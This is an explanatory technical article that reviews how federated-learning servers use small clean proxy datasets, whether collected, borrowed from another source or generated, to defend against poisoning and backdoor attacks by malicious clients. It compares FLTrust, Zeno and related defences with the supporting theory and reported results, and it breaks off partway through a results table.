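# Proxy clean datasets for defending federated learning: how closely they must match the clients' data, and whether generative models can supply them

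## What a server-side defence does and why it needs clean data

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a central server, which merges the clients' changes into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo libraries in mind. Google has since used it to predict the next word on its Android keyboard, and WeBank has used it to predict credit risk, as Cao, Fang and colleagues noted in *FLTrust* (2020).

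The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check that a client computed its change honestly. A server-side defence is a procedure the server runs on incoming changes to limit the harm from bad ones. Many defences judge the changes with a small dataset that the server holds and believes to be clean, meaning that no attacker has planted or altered any of its examples or labels. However, the server usually has no such dataset, and the privacy rules that make federated learning attractive also make one hard to get.

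### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of clients, $S_t$, and broadcasts the current global model to them as a list of parameters $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own examples, usually for several passes, which gives it a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The client sends back the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the client update. The server then takes a weighted average:

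$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

$n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the selected clients, so a client with 600 examples gets twice the weight of one with 300. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. The cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

### What an attacker can do to it

A Byzantine client is one that may send any update, through fault or malice. A malicious client can tamper with its training examples and then train normally (data poisoning), or write the update directly (model poisoning). Model poisoning can reproduce any data poisoning attack, since the attacker can compute the update that the poisoned data would produce and send that.

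Attackers also have different goals. Untargeted poisoning aims to ruin the global model's overall accuracy or to stop training from converging. A backdoor adds a hidden response to a trigger and leaves the model's ordinary behaviour intact. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds but classifies other images correctly.

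A plain average doesn't protect against either. Suppose three clients with equal amounts of data are updating a single parameter, and two honest clients send +1.0 and +1.2. To make the average −5, the third sends −17.2, since (1.0 + 1.2 − 17.2) / 3 = −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that, for any weighted sum in which every client has a nonzero weight, one client that knows the other updates can make the result any vector it chooses.

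An update of −17.2 is easy to spot beside updates of +1.0 and +1.2, and a server could defend against it by capping the size of updates. Backdoors are harder to detect. To plant one, a malicious client trains its model both to have low error on normal examples and to give the attacker's label on triggered ones. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) pointed out in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* that training for low error on normal examples makes the malicious update statistically similar to an honest one.

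The two goals call for different measurements.

| Metric | What it measures | Defender wants |
|---|---|---|
| Main-task accuracy | Share of ordinary test examples that the global model classifies correctly | High |
| Test error rate | Share of ordinary test examples that it gets wrong | Low |
| Attack success rate (in some papers, backdoor accuracy) | Share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output | Low |
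| Robustness accuracy | Share of triggered inputs that still receive their correct label | High |

Main-task accuracy alone can't show whether a model has a backdoor. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, plain averaging under attack produced a model with 84.91% main-task accuracy and a 99.89% attack success rate. With an ideal filter that removed every malicious update, the figures were 85.23% and 1.43%. Attack success stayed slightly above zero because even a clean model sometimes picks the attacker's label by mistake. Attack success and robustness accuracy need not add up to 100%, since a model can also give a triggered image a label that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's.

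Papers on defences that filter updates often also report true-positive and false-positive rates. Xu and colleagues count an accepted honest update as a true positive and an accepted malicious one as a false positive. A paper that treats catching an attacker as the positive outcome would instead count a rejected malicious update as a true positive and a rejected honest one as a false positive. Results also depend on which attacks are tested. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing defences, therefore takes the best test accuracy reached during training under each attack and reports the lowest of these. This worst-case figure can still overstate a defence's performance, because a model whose accuracy peaks early and then collapses keeps its peak score.

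### Comparing the clients with one another

The oldest defences use no data at the server. They replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot drag far.

The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and keeps the clients' middle value. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) adapted it to the federated setting in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by its summed squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is now the number of clients and $f$ the number of malicious ones the server allows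 for. It keeps only the update with the lowest score. A common variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

In the three-client example the median is 1.0, and the attack fails. But all of these rules rely on where most of the updates lie, and an attacker who controls most of the clients can decide where that is. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and the geometric median tolerates corruption only up to half the total weight.

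Having an honest majority does not remove the error, either. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by the squared distance between its output and the honest clients' average, divided by the variance of the honest updates (their mean squared distance from that average). They show that any rule with a finite worst case needs $n > 2f$, and that its worst case is then at least

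$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the bound is a third of the variance among honest clients. With 40 malicious it is twice that variance, and with 49 it is 24.5 times. No other statistic of the same kind gets below this bound. The bound scales with how much the honest clients differ, and in federated learning they differ a lot.

### Why honest updates look like outliers

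Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. The data in a federation is usually non-IID across clients. For example, one person may photograph dogs and another food, so each trains the model on a different part of the task and their updates point in different directions.

Researchers mostly simulate this by dividing up a public dataset. In the scheme of Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, each client draws its own class proportions $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions:

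$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the overall class mix. A very large $\alpha$ gives every client the overall mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class. The effect on training can be large before any attacker appears: in the most skewed settings that Hsu and colleagues tried, plain averaging reached 30.1% on CIFAR-10, against 86.0% for training with all the data in one place.

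The Dirichlet split is still common, but papers use different terms for how skewed it is. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats $\alpha = 0.5$ as severe, while Xu and colleagues use 0.5 as their default and reserve "extreme" for 0.1. Comparing the values of $\alpha$ is therefore safer than comparing the labels.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a small example of how differences between honest clients' data affect robust rules. An odd number of honest clients each hold either +1 or −1, and one value has one more client than the other. The true average is close to zero, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return the majority's value and so ignore nearly half the clients.

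The same thing happened on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients, unequal class sizes and no attacker. On non-IID clients, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 89.90% for Krum, 82.60% for the geometric median and 80.36% for the coordinate-wise median. The robust rules had in effect learned only the two or three largest classes. With the data spread evenly, all three robust rules scored between 97.7% and 98.7%.

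An attacker can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. Karimireddy and colleagues had 5 of 25 clients copy one honest client's update every round, which skewed the set of updates towards that client's data. Accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the coordinate-wise median, because both favour updates close to the others, while undefended averaging held at 92.73%. Inspecting the copies could not have exposed them as false, since each was identical to an honest update.

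The disagreement also makes backdoors harder to stop. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that MultiKrum kept robustness accuracy at about 54% against a simple backdoor when clients had evenly mixed data, but only 0.42% when the data were highly uneven ($\alpha = 0.1$). They were comparing MultiKrum with their own method and may not have tuned it as well, but poor tuning is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Mixing the updates before applying a robust rule, another defence that needs no server data, recovers part of the loss.

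### What the server can do with data of its own

A proxy dataset is data that the server holds and uses in place of the clients' data when judging their updates. Papers also call it a root, validation, auxiliary or calibration dataset. Because no client contributed to it, the server can use it to check updates without assuming that most of them are sound. *GuardFed* (2025) observes that defences that evaluate updates in this way typically depend on a clean dataset curated by the server.

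One use is as a reference direction. The server trains on the proxy dataset for the same round, obtains an update $g_0$ of its own, and measures the angle between it and each client's update by the cosine similarity

$$c_k = \frac{\langle \Delta_k, g_0\rangle}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|g_0\|}$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposed. FLTrust, the best-known defence of this type, gives clients with a higher cosine more weight and ignores those with a negative one.

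The server can also apply a loss test, which runs each client's model on the proxy examples and rejects models with high error. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) does this with generated examples. The test suits untargeted poisoning, which raises the model's error. It is weaker against a backdoor, because the attacker has trained the model to do well on clean examples, which don't contain the trigger.

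For that case, the server can use the proxy dataset to test how a model behaves under some manipulation. Xu and colleagues have the server run training in reverse on each client's model, raising its error on clean proxy examples instead of lowering it. The parameters that serve the backdoor are mostly inactive on clean inputs, and a backdoored model's error rises faster and further than that of an honest client's model, so the server can tell the two apart without knowing the trigger.

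Finally, the server can use the proxy dataset as extra training data and include its own update in the average as if it came from one more client. Cao and colleagues considered this variant of FLTrust and advised against it. Their server dataset was small and might not match the clients' data, yet its update would have received full trust and diluted the honest clients' contributions.

### Three demands, and why a server may fail them

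The proxy dataset has to be clean. It also has to come from a source the server trusts, because data can be clean without the server having any reason to believe it is. If the examples come from the clients or from a website that anyone can edit, an attacker may be able to choose the data that the server uses to assess the attack.

The proxy dataset also has to resemble the clients' pooled data in its classes, their proportions and the appearance of the examples. A difference in proportions is a label-mix mismatch. One way to measure it is to add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class proportions, as *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) does to compare each client with the whole population. This distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 2 for mixes with no class in common. If the clients' pooled data cover ten classes equally and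 the proxy dataset covers only five of them equally, the distance is 1. A difference in appearance within a class, such as drawings of dogs against photographs of dogs, is a domain gap, which this distance does not measure.

Xu and colleagues state that their method needs some overlap between the proxy data and the clients' data, since otherwise the server would be reversing training on an unrelated task. In their main experiments they used 1% of the original training set as the proxy dataset, so it matched the clients' data in classes and appearance, which a real server could not count on.

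The theory also depends on the server's data. Cao and colleagues prove an error bound for FLTrust that holds even when most clients are malicious, but they assume that the server's examples and every client's examples come from the same distribution. This assumption replaces the one that most clients are honest, but it is also doubtful.

How doubtful this is depends on the task. For digit recognition, the server can pay people to write and label a hundred digits, and for its keyboard, Google had employees type the text. But organisations tend to choose federated learning where such substitutes are poor. McMahan and colleagues listed among its ideal uses those where training on real device data beats training on the proxy data available in the data centre. They noted that chat messages read little like Wikipedia and that phone photographs probably differ from those on Flickr. The server also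 cannot easily measure how much its data differ from the clients' data, since it cannot see the latter. Zafar and colleagues call clean validation datasets unrealistic in privacy-preserving federated learning, which seems too strong for digits and keyboards but about right for rare medical scans.

Updates can leak information about the examples behind them, so some deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined update. The server then cannot compare, score or probe any single client, however good its proxy dataset is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued on this ground that defences which inspect individual updates are incompatible with federated learning as its designers intended it. Most defences that use proxy data assume the server can see each update.

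### How a generative model produces labelled examples

A server that cannot collect or borrow suitable data might generate it. Xu and colleagues suggest that current generative models make this easy, and they name two kinds of model.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from a set of real ones. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to give real images higher probabilities and generated images lower ones, and adjusting the generator so that its images receive higher probabilities. If training succeeds, the generated images resemble the real set and each new $z$ gives a different image. Training can also fail, leaving a generator that produces the same few images whatever the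 $z$. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a class label $y$, so the server can generate an image for the class "truck" and store it with that label. GAN training ordinarily needs real images, which a server in a federation may not have. The server can instead use a pre-trained generator such as StyleGAN-XL, whose developers trained it on public images.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer takes a real image $x_0$ and blends it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

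$$x_t = \sqrt{s_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-s_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $s_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as the step number $t$ rises. A neural network receives the blend, the step number and a description of the image, and training adjusts it to predict the noise. To make a new image, the server starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats for tens or hundreds of steps. The description steers every step. In Stable Diffusion it is a line of text, so the server can enter "a photo of a truck" and file the result under "truck".

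With either kind of model, an image's label is the class the server requested, but the image may show something else. How a generated truck looks also depends on the generator's training images, which may differ from the clients' images.

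## The case for collecting a small matching dataset

The most direct way for a server to get a proxy dataset is to have employees or paid workers produce and label examples like the clients'. This makes sense only if a few examples are enough, because a server that could collect a large matching dataset would have little need for the clients. The best-known evidence that a few are enough comes from FLTrust, in which Cao and colleagues used 100 examples. They argue that rules such as Krum and the median fail because the server has no "root of trust", which a dataset of its own supplies.

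### How FLTrust weighs the clients' updates

FLTrust starts from the cosine $c_k$ between the server's own update $g_0$ and each client's update $\Delta_k$. The server replaces negative cosines with zero, which gives the client's trust score. It also rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ without changing its direction. The global update is the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

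$$g = \frac{\sum_k \max(0, c_k)\,\dfrac{\|g_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k \max(0, c_k)}$$

The server's own update affects only each client's weight in this average and the maximum length of the step, and is not itself included in the average.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and an attacker sends (−10, 0). The honest clients' cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, and their updates already have length 1. The attacker's cosine is −1, so its trust score is zero. FLTrust gives

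$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\ -0.8)}{0.8 + 0.6} = \frac{(1.0,\ 0)}{1.4} \approx (0.71,\ 0)$$

while the plain mean is about (−2.87, −0.07), which moves the model backwards.

If FLTrust did not set negative cosines to zero, the attacker would have a weight of −1, the three weights would add up to 0.4, and the result would be (5, 0), a step five times too long. A second attacker sending the same update would bring the sum of the weights to −0.6 and the result to (−5, 0). Rescaling limits the influence of attackers whose cosine is positive. If the attacker sends (10, 100), its cosine is about 0.1, so it gets some weight. FLTrust then gives (0.67, 0.07), but without rescaling it would give (1.33, 6.64).

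Cao and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with each step removed in turn. Without the zeroing, test error was 28% even with no attacker, and about 90% under untargeted attacks. Without the rescaling, a backdoor attack that multiplied its updates by the number of clients raised test error to 94%. The full method's test error was 5% or 6% in every case.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cao and colleagues also prove that FLTrust ends up near the best possible model $w^*$. After $t$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

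$$\|w_t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w_0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\,\eta E}{\rho}, \qquad E = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sqrt{d\ln 6 + \ln\frac{3}{\delta}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples in the server's dataset, $d$ the number of model parameters, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ a measure of how much gradients vary between examples. When $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks toward zero as training continues. The second term is an error floor that more training rounds cannot lower. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so going from 100 examples to 400 roughly halves it.

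The theorem holds for any number of malicious clients, but for the same reason, more data from honest clients does not lower the floor, which depends on the server's data. The floor also grows with the square root of $d$, and the network that Cao and colleagues trained on MNIST has more than 100,000 parameters, while the server has only 100 examples. The proof also assumes one training step per client per round and a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not have. For a real server, the most important assumption is still that its data and the clients' data come from the same distribution. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to expect 100 examples to be enough for a neural network, and the case for FLTrust rests mainly on its experiments.

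### Results when the server's data match

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets: MNIST split evenly, MNIST split unevenly, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), smartphone sensor readings from 30 people doing everyday activities, and tissue images from colorectal cancer patients. In the uneven splits of the image datasets, about half the examples of each class went to one group of clients. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and the server had 100 examples.

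The table gives test error with no attack and under the Trim attack, in which malicious clients choose updates that push the model as far from the direction honest clients' updates would take it as trimmed-mean or median aggregation allows. The last column gives the backdoor attack's success rate.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | Plain average, Trim attack | Median, Trim attack | FLTrust, Trim attack | FLTrust, backdoor success |
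|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even split | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| MNIST, uneven split | 4% | 5% | 28% | 43% | 6% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 11% | 90% | 27% | 14% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 18% | 81% | 75% | 20% | 2% |
| Phone sensors | 3% | 4% | 32% | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| Tissue images | 10% | 10% | 64% | 44% | 13% | 3% |

FLTrust raised the error by at most two percentage points when there was no attack. Under the Trim attack, its error was never more than four points above that of plain averaging without an attack. On unevenly split MNIST, it withstood existing attacks until 90% of the clients were malicious, while the median's error was already above 85% when 40% of them were malicious.

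FLTrust's accuracy does not come only from the server's own 100 examples. When Cao and colleagues trained a model on those examples alone, its error on unevenly split MNIST was 21%, against 5% for FLTrust. A dataset can evidently be too small to train a good model but large enough to show the rough direction of a good update. They also varied the dataset from 50 to 500 examples. With 100, the error under attack was already close to that of plain averaging with no attack, and larger datasets reduced it only slightly. The theorem's floor, by contrast, roughly halves between 100 and 400 examples, so the bound is a poor guide to how many a server needs.

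In all of these tests, the server's examples were a random sample of the clients' own clean data, which the experimenters then removed from the clients. No real server could draw such a sample, so these figures show what a well-matched dataset can do. A hand-made dataset may do worse, since FLTrust tolerated moderate bias towards one class in the server's data but failed when the bias was severe.

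### Later tests of FLTrust

Many developers now fine-tune a model centrally before federated training, and they can keep some of that data as a matching dataset. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested a similar setup in *Federated Art Chase*. They fine-tuned an image model on ten classes of sketches from the online game Quick, Draw! and kept 1,000 of the sketches as the server's dataset. Ten clients then trained only the model's last layer on other sketches from the same collection, chosen because the model's error on them was high. FLTrust cut backdoor success from 21.9% to 1.8% when 30% of the clients were malicious, and from 31.3% to 4.0% when 50% were malicious, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

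FLTrust gave no protection when all ten clients were malicious, because the server divides each trust score by the sum of all the scores. A client's weight therefore depends on how its score compares with the others, with no minimum standard. A client with a cosine of 0.01 gets full weight if all the others score zero, and if every update is malicious, the average is a blend of malicious updates. The theorem covers this case, but it bounds the distance from the best model, and a model close to the best one can still contain a backdoor.

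FLTrust has also done fairly well as a baseline in other people's experiments. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) compares it on non-IID clients with five aggregation rules that use no server data, including plain averaging. Under one untargeted attack, FLTrust had the highest accuracy on both Fashion-MNIST (88.5%) and CIFAR-10 (63.5%). Under another, it again led on Fashion-MNIST, but its 61.5% on CIFAR-10 was behind the coordinate-wise median at 65.5% and Krum at 84.0%. The Krum figure is so far above the others that it may be a misprint.

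In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) dispute that one dataset can serve all clients. They argue that if clients differ a lot, an honest client whose data look unlike the server's will send an update with low cosine similarity to the server's and lose its influence. They instead sort clients into groups with similar data and give each group an intermediate server with a matching clean dataset. Each intermediate server runs FLTrust within its group, and the central server combines the results. On CIFAR-10, this improved on FLTrust by more than 50% under the Trim attack and a similar attack aimed at Krum.

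That comparison favours the new method in two ways. Rassou and Gonzalez grouped the clients by the class that dominated their data, which a real server would not know, and they gave each of the ten groups 100 clean examples, for a total of 1,000 compared with FLTrust's 100. When they divided 100 examples among the groups instead, accuracy on MNIST with no attack fell from 96.27% to 78.82%, so part of the gain probably comes from having more clean data. They also report that they could not reproduce FLTrust's published accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they suspect that an undisclosed starting model or a preprocessing step explains the difference. Until the cause is known, the CIFAR-10 row in the table above deserves less confidence than the others.

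They also tried photographs from automatic cameras in three African wildlife areas with different landscapes, where the differences between clients are real. The Trim attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 63.83% to 42.97%, while the grouped version fell only from 64.55% to 60.29%. Oddly, plain averaging beat both, with and without attacks. Training lasted only 200 rounds, and the Trim attack targets rules other than plain averaging, so this isn't a reason to go undefended. It does suggest that a single server dataset can do harm when clients differ this much. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, similarly advises using one label-flipping defence's trusted proxy set with non-IID clients only if the set resembles the deployment data.

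### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

Instead of comparing directions, a server can try out each update on its own examples and see whether the model improves. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give each update $u$ the score

$$f(w) - f(w - \gamma u) - \lambda\|u\|^2$$

where $f$ is the model's loss on a few of the server's examples and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The updates here are gradients, which point towards higher loss, so the server subtracts them. The first two terms give the drop in loss, and the third penalises large updates, which do more damage if they are malicious. The server ranks the updates, discards the lowest-scoring ones and averages the rest. It must discard at least as many as there are malicious clients, so it needs an upper limit on their number, but the proof requires only one honest client.

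Four examples per round were enough in the experiments on CIFAR-10, but the server drew new ones each round, after the updates had arrived, so that attackers could not tailor their updates to them. A whole training run therefore needs a pool much larger than four. The theory also assumes that the loss on the server's examples equals, on average, the loss on the true data. To cover clients with different data, Xie and colleagues assume that the server holds the entire training set. That can be true in a data centre that distributes its own computations, but federated learning is meant to avoid collecting the clients' data on a server.

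In *Zeno++* (2019), Xie, Koyejo and Gupta adapted the method to clients that report at different times. With only one update in hand the server cannot rank anything, so it accepts or rejects each update against a threshold. To save computation it also estimates the drop in loss from the gradient $v$ on its own examples. It rescales the client's gradient to the length of $v$ and accepts it if

$$\gamma\langle v, u\rangle - \lambda\|u\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

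where $\epsilon$ sets how lenient the test is. Since $u$ and $v$ now have the same length, this is equivalent to

$$\cos(v,u) \ge \frac{\lambda}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

Zeno++ thus applies a threshold to nearly the same cosine that FLTrust uses as a weight. The threshold falls as $v$ gets shorter, so late in training, when gradients are small, updates in nearly any direction can pass. But rescaling keeps the accepted updates small too.

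In the CIFAR-10 experiments on Zeno++, the server had 2,500 images. When 8 of 10 clients sent their gradients reversed and multiplied by ten, Zeno++ still made reasonable progress and did much better than training on the server's images alone, though it rejected about half of the honest updates. Its convergence proof also allows some mismatch between the server's data and the clients' data. The error bound increases with the squared distance between the gradients on the two datasets.

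*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) tests a defense that uses server data to screen updates before applying a robust rule. For each client, the server computes the global model with and without that client's update and compares the two on its validation examples. It then removes the clients whose inclusion raises the error rate, or the loss, the most. With 100 validation examples from MNIST and 20 of 100 clients malicious, the loss version in one case cut the trimmed mean's error from 23% to 12%, the level with no attack. With Krum, it only cut the error from 72% to 58%, probably because Krum keeps a single update. If the attackers send nearly identical updates, leaving out any one of them lets Krum pick another, so no single attacker appears to make a difference.

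Screening can also increase the error. When attackers designed their attack for Krum but the server used the trimmed mean, removing suspects by loss raised the error from 15% to 18%, because the server had removed honest clients. The server also has to know how many clients to remove, which Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) consider unrealistic in *FedVal*. They also criticise FLTrust as vulnerable to attacks that alter only a few key parameters. In their method, the server measures each client's loss separately for every class and compares it with the average over clients. Clients that do better than average get more weight, with extra credit for classes where the global model does worse. A client that holds the only good examples of a rare class can therefore gain influence, whereas Krum would probably discard it as an outlier. Valadi and colleagues report that the method withstands 80%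 malicious clients and can work with 10 validation examples per class.

### What theory proves about dishonest majorities

If half the clients are malicious and send what honest clients would send, shifted by a fixed amount, the server sees two identically shaped clouds of points and cannot calculate which one is honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses an example of this kind to show why estimation fails once honest data are no longer the majority. The paper then shows that if a fraction $h$ of the data is honest, an algorithm can still return a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The length of the list depends on $h$, not on the amount of data.

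The learner can then use a few trusted examples to pick the right entry. If the two clouds are far apart, one trusted example is enough. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model. The learner has a large untrusted dataset, of which a fraction $h$ is real, and a small verified one guaranteed to come from the same distribution as the real part. Choosing among $L$ estimates takes on the order of $\log L$ verified examples, so squaring the length of the list only doubles the number needed.

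Later work found that a small amount of verified data is enough in other problems too. *A Data Prism* (2017) studies crowd workers, most of them unreliable, who answer many yes-or-no questions. It proves that the number of verified answers needed does not grow with the number of questions. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives guarantees for learning simple cut-off rules when most of the workers are adversarial. However, verified examples can only be used to choose from the algorithm's list of candidate estimates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the final estimate was inaccurate too.

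Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, bring this theory to federated learning and skip the list. The server looks for directions in which the clients' updates are unusually spread out, since an attacker who wants to move the average far has to create such a spread. It removes the clients that stand out most in those directions and repeats until only a few widely spread directions remain. In those few it uses its own clean gradient, and in all the others it uses the average of the remaining clients. The server's small dataset then has to determine a handful of directions instead of every parameter. The expected error is at most of the order of

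$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{h}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where $m$ is again the number of server examples and $r$ is the number of examples each client uses. This bound is for an attacker who corrupts clients at random. If the attacker can choose which clients to corrupt, the second term is larger. The comparable bound for Zeno has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Liu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which means that no other method can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor in general.

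In principle, therefore, the method can tolerate a dishonest majority, provided that some clients are honest and the server has some clean data. The bound only doubles when the honest share falls from 80% to 20%. But the result assumes that honest clients and the server all draw from one distribution, so it doesn't cover non-IID clients, whose honest updates are spread out as well. It also requires the number of clients to be at least of the order of $d/h$. The MNIST experiment fell well short of this, using 500 clients, 400 of them malicious, to train a network with about 25,000 parameters, for which the condition requires roughly 100,000 clients. The method still outperformed Zeno and training on the server's 50 clean examples alone, though it faced only simple attacks (random noise and reversed gradients).

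### What it costs to collect the data

If a worker needs ten seconds per image, labelling 100 images takes about 17 minutes. Cao and colleagues argue that a service provider can usually collect a dataset this small, and they cite the text that Google's employees typed for its keyboard. Using its own staff also lets the provider control where the examples come from. In their paper on Zeno++, Xie and colleagues suggest getting the data instead from a trusted third party, or from trusted clients that upload some of their data with noise added to protect privacy. A provider that has fine-tuned its model centrally, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did, already has labelled data for the task.

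However, the figure of 100 examples comes from tasks with at most ten classes, which is about ten per class, the same rate as in FedVal. At that rate, the 151 categories of wildlife photographs would take about 1,500 examples, and separate datasets for each group of clients would multiply that total. The collection may also need repeating. Fang and colleagues warn that their screening makes the global model slower to learn from new data, because honest updates based on it can look malicious, and outdated examples on the server would make this worse.

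Finding the examples can be harder than labelling them. Anyone can write a digit, but colorectal tissue images have to come from patients who have agreed to share them, and labelling them takes a pathologist. In the FLTrust experiment, the 100 tissue images came from the clients' own data.

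## The case for using data from a different source

A server that cannot get examples matching the clients' data can often get related ones. A carmaker whose customers' cars are learning to recognise objects on the road can send out test vehicles or generate street scenes in a simulator. Mai, La and Zhang (2022), in *Federated Learning with Server Learning*, used this example to argue that servers usually have some training data, and that it can help even when it differs from the clients' pooled data. They assumed that clients were honest. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, extended the idea to malicious clients and reported that with a small, visibly different dataset, training can succeed even when most clients are malicious.

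Mai and colleagues use the server's data to train the global model as well as to judge updates. The FLTrust paper had advised against this. To limit the risk of relying too much on the server's data, they give the training on it a low weight.

### From filtering to server training

In each round the server samples 20 clients, sends them the global model $w_t$ and receives their updates $\Delta_k$. It then filters the updates using $f_0$, the average loss on its own data. Mai and colleagues tried two filters. The angle filter keeps every update whose cosine with $-\nabla f_0(w_t)$, the direction that lowers the server's loss fastest, is zero or more. This is FLTrust's cut-off without the weighting. The loss filter gives each update the score

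$$s_k = -\langle \Delta_k, \nabla f_0(w_t)\rangle - \rho\,\|\Delta_k\|^2$$

and drops the lower-scoring half. The score is close to the one in Zeno++, but the server ranks the updates instead of applying a threshold and does not rescale them first.

The server next takes the geometric median of the updates that remain and shortens the result if its length exceeds a limit $\tau$:

$$\bar w = w_t + \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|u\|}\right)u, \qquad u = \mathrm{GeoMed}\{\Delta_k : k \text{ passed the filter}\}$$

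The limit is there for rounds in which malicious updates outnumber honest ones even after filtering. Finally, the server takes ten training steps on its own data, starting from $\bar w$:

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\gamma\,\nabla f_0(y)$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the server's data pull on the model, and the result is the next global model.

The geometric median needs an honest majority, and the loss filter can create one. If 60% of clients are malicious, a sample of 20 contains 12 malicious clients and 8 honest ones on average. A perfect filter would remove 10 of the malicious clients, leaving 8 honest clients and 2 malicious ones. If 75% are malicious, even a perfect filter would leave 5 of each, so honest clients would not be a majority.

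### Cursive letters and borrowed photographs

Mai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients, and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 45 classes, with 450 clients. For each dataset, the server had 900 examples from a different source. For EMNIST, they typed each character in a cursive computer font at five angles and four sizes. Many EMNIST classes include both capital and small letters, but the typed versions had only one or the other. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs from STL-10, another public image set, with 100 for each of nine matching classes. The server had no examples of CIFAR-10's tenth class, frogs, because STL-10 doesn't include them.

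These datasets are poor substitutes for the clients' data. The best model Mai and colleagues could train on either dataset alone reached about 22% accuracy.

Half of the malicious clients trained normally, then reversed their updates and scaled them by a random factor between 0.1 and 10.1. The other half trained on data with every label shifted to the next class. The table gives accuracy with the loss filter, server training at weight 0.1, both, or neither. The server used the geometric median and the length limit throughout.

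| Clients' data | Malicious clients | Neither | Filter only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, α = 0.1 | 0% | 85.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
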